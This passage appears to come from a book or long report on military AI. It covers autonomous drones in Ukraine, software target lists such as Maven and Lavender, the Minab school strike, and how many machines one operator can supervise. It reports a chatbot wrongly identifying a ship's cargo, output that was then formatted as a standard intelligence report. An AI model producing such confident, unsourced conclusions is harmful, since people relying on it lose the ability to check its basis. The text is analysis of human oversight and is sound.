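Investigators had much more to examine in Zaporizhzhia, where the Russian drone mentioned earlier exploded near a filling station on 6 July 2026. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The New York Times conducted the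 original investigation, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its evidence in detail.

The drone was a Molniya and flew in a group of about six. Ukrainian air defence detected no radio transmissions from any of them, and the Molniyas that investigators examined had no antennas. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it does not establish that software chose a target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without transmitting.

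The important evidence came from the drone's computer, in which investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which sell for a few hundred dollars. The unencrypted data on them included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack. They concluded that a Russian crew had sent the drone to the filling station and left its software to choose the exact target there, such as a propane tank.

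Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. But the New York Times photographed them in two other drones that had failed to explode, and its article does not show the wreck of the one that killed three people. Ukrainian officials and experts interpreted the code, and their country is a party to the war. The evidence is therefore strong that Russia was using drones of this type without operators. It is somewhat weaker that the drone that killed the three people was identical to the intact ones, though similar wrecks from before the attack make this likely.

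The role of autonomous targeting in the deaths is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It had not misidentified them as a target. A pilot with working video might have avoided the wall, or might have hit it too. People made civilian deaths likely before launch, when they decided to send explosives to a filling station among apartment buildings. None of these reports mentions any military use of the station.

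The software's choice was also narrow. Somebody had already selected the filling station, and picking a propane tank there is closer to aiming than to searching a valley for any launcher. The drone would still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon if no operator had selected the tank, though one could argue that the station was the target and the crew had selected it. Either way, nobody could call the drone off when people ran for shelter.

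The city has since adapted to the software with defences that include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheets set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone that no longer recognises a propane tank may fly on to something else, so the sheets could move the danger to another street.

### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Ukraine has serious reasons for wanting autonomy. Besides the brigade that lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, The Cipher Brief cites 200,000 soldiers absent without leave and two million men evading mobilisation. Frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and some have only 30 percent. Russia's elite Rubicon drone unit hunts Ukrainian crews along with their antennas and satellite terminals.

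Terminal guidance already relieves much of this pressure while a person still chooses each target. Suppose a crew has to hit ten vehicles and every launch keeps it in an exposed position for 20 minutes. At a hit rate of 15 percent it needs about 67 launches and 22 hours. At 75 percent it needs 13 launches and less than four and a half hours. New operators can learn to use guided drones in as little as 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, so a brigade can also replace the people it loses sooner. (A pilot trained in half an hour has learned to lock on to a lorry, and probably not to tell whose lorry it is.)

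Letting the drone search has further benefits. The crew needs no antenna for the enemy to find, and can leave as soon as the drone is in the air. One person can launch many drones. But guidance already provides a saving without search, so these further benefits alone have to justify the extra danger to civilians.

That danger varies greatly by location. Along parts of the front where almost all civilians have left, a searching drone that picks the wrong target will mostly hit wrecks or its own side's vehicles. A supply road far behind the front may carry buses and vans, and in the earlier example, with 50 civilian vehicles around two military ones, more than a fifth of attacks went wrong. Fibre-optic cable also works best in the empty strip near the front, so a pilot could often stay connected in the places where searching would do least harm. Cable does not reach the distant road, so a crew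 that cannot lock on to a convoy there before the jamming starts may have to let it go.

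## Checking targets that software proposes

A drone pilot who locks on to a lorry has usually found it herself on live video, but officers in a headquarters increasingly choose targets from a list that software has drawn up. The officers may approve every attack, which keeps a human in the loop, but the software has already determined which people and buildings they consider and much of what they know about each. Their approval is a real decision only if they can find out when an entry is wrong.

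### From sensor data to an approval screen

The best-documented system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. More than 100,000 people now use Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

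Maven's three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage, according to Defense One (2026). If its users were hunting the rocket launcher in the valley, image-recognition software would search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembled one. Maven would put this detection on a map alongside other information, such as intercepted signals and intelligence reports. Engineers call combining sources in this way data fusion. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024. An analyst would confirm or reject the label. Once she selected the launcher, the software would rank the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. She could then order the attack from the same screen.

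Data fusion saves a lot of work, but it can make evidence look stronger than it is, because the map could show the same symbol whether the sources are independent or copied from one another. Suppose a building has a 50 percent chance of being an enemy headquarters, and three sources identify it as one, each of them right 80 percent of the time. If the sources are independent, the odds that it is a headquarters are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98 percent. If two of the sources copied the label from the third, the officer has only one source, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

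A correct detection can also lead to a bad attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes one such attack during the 2019 US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching the surveillance feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, a labourer named Barakat, who said his friends were driving him home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

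The Avengers platform in Delta, Ukraine's command-and-control system, detects potential targets, and people validate them. The Cipher Brief raises the question of when exhausted staff stop really validating targets and start approving them without any check that could lead to a refusal. There seem to be no public figures on how long Ukrainian staff spend on each target or how many they reject.

### How many hours a proper check takes

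A force that receives more proposals can assign more people to check them, so it can still check each one as carefully. The table shows the work involved in reviewing 1,000 targets.

| Time per target | Person-hours | Staff needed to finish within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | One person, in less than a shift |
| 2 minutes | 33 | Five people on eight-hour shifts |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 people on eight-hour shifts, 14 at a time |
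| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 people on eight-hour shifts, about 83 at a time |

Shallow review is therefore partly a staffing choice. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, and a military that can fire hundreds of them can afford 42 reviewers. It may struggle to find enough people with security clearance who can interpret satellite images, but it can train them before a war.

Reviewers only have to check the targets that forces intend to attack, not everything that software detects. The Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 assets in a week, and spending 20 minutes on each would take 4,000 hours, or 100 people working 40-hour weeks. If Ukrainian forces had munitions to attack only 2,000 of those assets, 17 people could review all 2,000.

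Maven's supporters tend to present smaller staffs as an achievement. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of the larger staff's work was drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of 60 people. Even if Maven eliminated all the collecting, 20 people would have a third as much time to think about each target. Cukor's percentages were a remark rather than a measurement, and software now does some of the analysis too, but the smaller staff probably gives each target less attention than the larger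 one did.

A force may also have reviewed targets long before it strikes them. If a force is planning to start a war, three people working eight hours a day could review 1,000 targets in two weeks, spending 20 minutes on each. The rate of one target every 86 seconds on the first day in Iran therefore does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. But an early review goes out of date, so somebody has to check each target again shortly before the attack. Even a 20-minute review is of little use if the reviewer can see only the database entry that the software used.

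### Lavender

The best-known account of very fast approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants, and it scored other people by how closely their data matched. Being in a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

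According to the investigation, the army approved broad use of these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

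If one in ten of the 37,000 people Lavender marked was marked wrongly, checking each target's sex would have caught few of the 3,700 mistakes. The check would expose a mistake when the software marked a woman, since the armed groups have hardly any female fighters, but it would miss a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so Lavender could have made those 3,700 mistakes by wrongly marking fewer than two in every thousand uninvolved people. An error rate of one in ten among the marked people therefore doesn't show that the software was often wrong about uninvolved people. The same arithmetic applied to the munition searching among civilian vehicles.

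Approving 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working eight-hour days could finish in a month. Israel called up around 300,000 reservists at the start of the war, so a shortage of people alone is unlikely to explain the 20 seconds.

The Israeli military denied the main claims in a statement to The Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

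The two accounts differ less about the software than they seem to, since a database that combines intelligence about people can easily produce a ranked list. They conflict over what officers did with it. Records of how long each approval took and how many names officers rejected would largely settle that, but no outside inquiry appears to have obtained them or examined the system. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own investigation found several cases in which Israeli strikes mistakenly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas. This supports the claim that errors occurred but does not establish that Lavender caused them. The 10 percent and 20-second figures still come from +972's sources, although later articles often state them as established facts.

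The officers also described rules under which strikes would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had made no mistakes. They said that early in the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The army often attacked the men at home, where they were easier to find. The army denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said it assessed the proportionality of each strike.

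Suppose that 100 strikes on homes each kill the targeted man and, on average, five other civilians. If ten of the targeted men are not militants, 510 civilians die. Perfect identification would prevent those ten strikes and save 60 civilians. Allowing no more than one bystander's death per strike would save at least 400, though the army would have to give up many attacks or wait until the men were elsewhere. Without this stricter limit, an officer who spent 20 minutes checking each name would still approve the strikes that cause most of the deaths.

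### The targets in Iran

US officials have spoken more openly about their software than Israeli officials have. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said its AI systems helped staff get through vast amounts of information, while humans made the final decision on what to attack and when.

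The United States and Israel began their attacks on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. If both counts measure the same thing, the pace fell after the first day to roughly 330 targets a day, or about one every four minutes. This would fit a campaign that began with a list drawn up before the war, and it suggests that planners had some freedom to decide which targets had to be struck on the first day.

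### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the Guard still used the neighbouring site.

#### What official bodies have found

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

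The one detailed official finding comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September 2026. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, and found no evidence of military use of the building. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission's report says the United States acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission considered this worse than negligence because it believed the attackers knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck anyway.

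Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also concluded the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission is not a court, and its "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial.

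#### What anonymous officials have told reporters

Accounts of the software's role come from the press. The most complete is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The officials described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the database used for targeting. The school also had a website, and Reuters consulted archived copies of it for *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using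 outdated targeting data*, published in The Straits Times.

Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, people had taken hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

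The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have caught the error, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by about 90 percent, leaving Central Command with one person instead of ten. Nobody from the Central Command team reviewed the school, partly because commanders had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the error.

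In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources who include former military officials blame the thousands of people who build target lists ahead of possible wars, and think AI would have been unlikely to overlook the changes at the site. This is compatible with the other account, since some people could have failed to update the record and others could then have trusted software to notice. But all these sources are anonymous, and each may have reasons to blame a supplier, a rival office or the defense secretary. The UN's version also includes a supposed commander at the site, whom the officials' account does not mention. Only the Pentagon's report could show whether planners were aiming at a man, a building they thought was a headquarters, or both.

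The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack a school. The reporting does suggest that several people approved the attack without anyone comparing the database entry with a recent picture. A reviewer with 20 minutes could have made that comparison, but if she had spent the time confirming that the coordinates matched the entry, the school would still have been on the target list.

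#### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more open-source information, such as public websites and maps, and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new function had already caught some anomalies.

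The changes address the right problem, but Maven still cannot correct the intelligence databases by itself. If nobody corrects an entry that Maven flags, the error will remain for the next user.

The new check could also make people less careful. Suppose that ten of 1,000 entries are out of date and that reviewers working alone catch six, leaving four. If the software catches five of the ten, and reviewers who have come to rely on it catch only one in ten of the rest, four or five mistakes remain, which is no improvement. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss what it does not flag automation bias. A commander can test for this by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

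### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI-assisted mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. CNN cited four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has issued a statement. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives many of the details.

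An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams preparing when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. Which chatbot the analyst used and what prompted the officials to look again are unknown.

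Formatting the answer with AI may have mattered nearly as much as the original mistake, because it made a chatbot's answer look like any other intelligence report. A commander would know to be wary of an answer that visibly came from a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

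Human review prevented the boarding because officials went back to the source of the claim and, with the ship still at sea, had time to do so. It is less reassuring that they checked so late. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them. One simple rule would require every intelligence report to state which conclusions came from AI and to link to the documents behind them.

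### Software, data, tempo or permitted harm

No single remedy would have worked for all these cases, though people often describe them all as AI errors. In the table, we assume the disputed accounts are accurate.

| Case | What mainly went wrong | A check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Barisha, 2019 | People misjudged who was in a vehicle that software had found | Watching the vehicle for longer |
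| Gaza, 2023–24 | The software marked some of the wrong people, and the rules allowed many civilian deaths | Independent evidence on each person, and a stricter limit on civilian deaths |
| Minab, 2026 | A database entry was years out of date | Looking at a recent picture |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Reading the manifest |

Only the chatbot's mistake and some of Lavender's clearly began with the software. Militaries have attacked the wrong building because of old data even when no AI was involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong, and the databases that should have warned them still listed the embassy at its former address.

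Bad data is more dangerous when a force strikes faster. According to Lawfare, AI lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale. If one entry in 200 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes a mistake every other day on average, so it can look for the cause before making many more. At 1,000 targets a day, it averages five mistakes on the first day, probably before anyone has confirmed the first. Striking fewer targets a day would limit the damage even if reviewers found no errors, whereas taking longer over each check would help only if they looked at something other than the faulty entry.

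Better software might still reduce civilian deaths overall, by detecting a playground that a tired analyst missed. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. The record so far offers little support for this. Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Looser rules could have raised civilian deaths even if the software made each identification more accurate.

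## Putting one person in charge of several machines

An officer who reviews targets at a desk can leave the flying to others, but forces that are short of people would like one operator both to run several drones and to approve their attacks. In such a human-machine team, the machines continuously fly, search and avoid collisions, while the person sets the task and authorises force. An operator might tell four drones to search a valley for rocket launchers. Software would divide the ground among them, plan their routes and bring back any drone with a low battery. The operator would step in when a drone found something shaped like a launcher or had a problem its software could not solve. While she dealt with that drone, the other three would have to operate without her supervision.

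### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of machines one person can run "fan-out", a measure that *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich. Fan-out depends on how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, called neglect time (NT), and how long the person then needs to correct it or give it a new task, called interaction time (IT).

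Each machine therefore goes through a cycle of NT + IT seconds and needs the person for IT of them. If she moves from one machine to the next without a pause, she can run as many machines as there are interactions that fit into one cycle:

machines per operator = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A drone that can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention has a 75-second cycle, so one operator can run five. If the operator has to spend 45 seconds reviewing an attack each time, the cycle grows to 105 seconds and she can run only about two. A company's claim of five drones per operator may therefore be accurate for searches but not for attacks.

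Most interactions will not be attacks. If one in ten needs a 45-second review and the rest take 15 seconds, the average is 18 seconds and she can run about four drones. But the average is little help when two drones find launchers at the same moment, because she has to finish the 45-second review of the first before she can start on the second. At 40 km/h, the second launcher can drive 500 metres in that time.

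Better software raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interactions. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, though they expected the number to depend heavily on the task. The US Army is trying to lengthen neglect time for drones that fly with helicopters. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Major General Cain Baker wants the drones to manoeuvre around a threat without asking the crew about every sighting. He compared them to the scout helicopter crews he used to fly with, who did not call him constantly.

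The largest gains come from giving one command to many machines. If a 15-second order to search a wood goes to ten drones, it takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time per drone, and the formula gives a fan-out of 41. The time needed to review attacks does not fall in this way unless the drones are all going to hit the same target. If ten drones find ten different vehicles, reviewing the attacks still takes seven and a half minutes.

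### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that the operator is never late and is busy for every second of the cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the 75-second example, three drones would occupy the operator 60 percent of the time and four would occupy her 80 percent, so three would be safer than five.

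Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell also added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

machines per operator = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because she has lost track of the situation and does not know that it needs attention. If the drones in the example wait an average of five seconds in the queue and ten seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls from five to three.

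To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with some flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when they were queuing for the operator's attention and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Including the waits lowered the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software.

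The smallest drop, 36 percent, came with the version that fired by itself, so even those operators overlooked aircraft that needed them. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. When the workload was high, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt vetoes as a safeguard when one person has several machines, because an operator who can overlook an aircraft for minutes can also miss a 30-second chance to stop it from firing.

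A better display might help. *FleetScape* (2026) points out that many control stations still spread information over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which makes it hard to keep the whole fleet in mind.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested much larger groups of machines in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. The final trial took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Their team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles moving through a model of the town. On the main days of measurement, the swarm had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

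Not all of the vehicles were active at once. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles immediately. In the first 35 minutes 74 of them set off, but many soon got in one another's way or ran into simulated enemies that disabled them. One person commanded the vehicles, but others changed batteries, watched for accidents and revived disabled drones.

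Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. About 3 percent of the 12,181 usable estimates were 60 or more out of 100, which they counted as overload. On the day of the visit, 16 percent of the estimates were that high while most of the visitors were there, and about 5 percent were afterwards. The longest overload lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active.

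The 3 percent is a rough figure. The researchers could not measure visual workload, probably a large part of the job, because no eye tracker would fit under the headset. They used an average from a model of another task instead. The noise meter failed on every shift, and they filled the gaps with values based on the readings they had. The two commanders were developers who had worked on the system for four years. A soldier with a few weeks' training might have found the job much harder.

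The commander's decisions matter more than the number of robots. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started its phases and ordered further tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could choose the vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. Printed square tags stood for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs, so nobody had to work out whether a person was a fighter. When a vehicle read a tag, its software looked up what the tag stood for, and the result triggered any response needed.

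The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can direct the movements of about 100 robots, but not that one person can judge their attacks. If each of 100 robots proposed one attack an hour and each review took 45 seconds, reviewing an hour's proposals would take 75 minutes. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* quotes Julie Adams, in remarks about delivery drones, describing the work as a first step rather than a final solution.

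### From simulated dogfights to uncrewed wingmen

Air forces are starting with far fewer machines per person, but much faster and more heavily armed ones. Much of their confidence comes from DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The contest favoured the program. It always received its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can guarantee, and it made head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

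The software soon moved into real aircraft. In December 2022 AI programs flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. The Air Force did not say who won. In C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), Frank Kendall, who flew in the jet while he was Air Force secretary, recalled that the testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day.

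The US Air Force now plans to field uncrewed wingmen called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which fly with crewed fighters and carry weapons or sensors for them. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that in an October 2026 test, an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A with broad tactical commands, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat.

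A fighter pilot has less attention to spare for drones than an operator on the ground. If flying her jet takes half her attention, she has 37.5 seconds left in each 75-second cycle, enough for two wingmen rather than five. Operating the drone controls can take much of that time. In an October 2025 test, an F-22 pilot directed an older drone with a tablet, and a General Atomics executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test*. By February 2026, General Atomics was testing control software that ran on the fighter itself.

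A pilot supervising an autonomous wingman also needs time to judge its unexpected behaviour. *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot's article in War on the Rocks, describes behaviour that is unexpected but correct, so she can't treat every surprise as a fault. The same software might save her life by distracting an opponent, or it might cause a collision. One way to reduce her workload is to move control to a command centre. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends leaving control with pilots when a mission needs quick adjustments and giving it to command centres when many aircraft have to strike together. A command centre has more people to review attacks, but it relies on a long-distance link that an enemy can jam.

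Kendall says that in simulations, crews with wingmen are easily beating crews without them and losing no crewed fighters. These results are encouraging, but he gave no numbers, and they depend on the designers' assumptions about the enemy and the radio link. Live tests are only beginning to check those assumptions. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew to Florida in early December 2026 for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters.

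### Who releases a wingman's weapons

A YFQ-44A fired an unarmed AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A has now fired one too, from an internal bay. Both aimed at "digital" targets that existed only in computers. The firings showed that the aircraft could release a missile on command, but did not test how well anyone would identify a real aircraft.

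The Air Force's announcement of the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), states that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In it, General Dale White says such tests confirm that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

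The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks an enemy aircraft and orders the shot, and the software then manoeuvres into position and times the launch. That would make the wingman semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. They are harder to reconcile if the pilot's "parameters", which the announcement does not define, could be an area of sky and a type of target, because the software would then choose which aircraft to shoot at. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the aircraft for service, included this question in his list of what Emerald Flag would test: "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" This suggests that, for now, a person selects the target.

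### Software for battle managers

The Air Force has also tested software with the people who direct a battle from the ground or from a radar aircraft, in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for each identified target. The third, that September, dealt with plans that combine elements such as routes, refuelling and support from other aircraft (known as courses of action). American, British and Canadian operators took part in the third experiment.

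| | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to recommend a weapon | No figure | Under 10 seconds |
| DASH 2: accuracy | About equal to the software | About equal to people; 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3: time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3: plans viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

The DASH 2 figures come from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Pentagon), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That report adds that a single change to the tool that scored 70 percent would have raised its score above 90 percent. The DASH 3 figures come from an Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

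The difference in DASH 3 is large, but it is between the best software and typical human performance. The article gives no average for the seven teams that built tools, and it doesn't explain who judged the plans or by what standard. Organisers had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. One American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team something to build on.

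Speed also creates a new problem for the person who chooses. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, reviewing the options for one problem would take 50 minutes. In practice, the person will look only at the few the software ranks highest.

Neither article gives an accuracy figure for people working with the software, although the DASH 2 demonstrations compared human-machine teams with people alone. The published numbers are evidence that software can plan faster than people and, in DASH 3, better, but they don't show whether a person improves the software's plans.

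### Whether a team beats its best member

Many officers believe that a person and a machine together will beat either one alone, the "centaur" claim that Scharre took from chess. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in December 2024 that the future lay in "the most effective human-machine teaming", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, however, told senators that a robot fighter will at some point be better than a crewed one, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*.

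Chess supported the centaur claim for some years. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer. That advantage faded as the programs improved. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly all games now end in draws, and human skill seldom adds enough to win.

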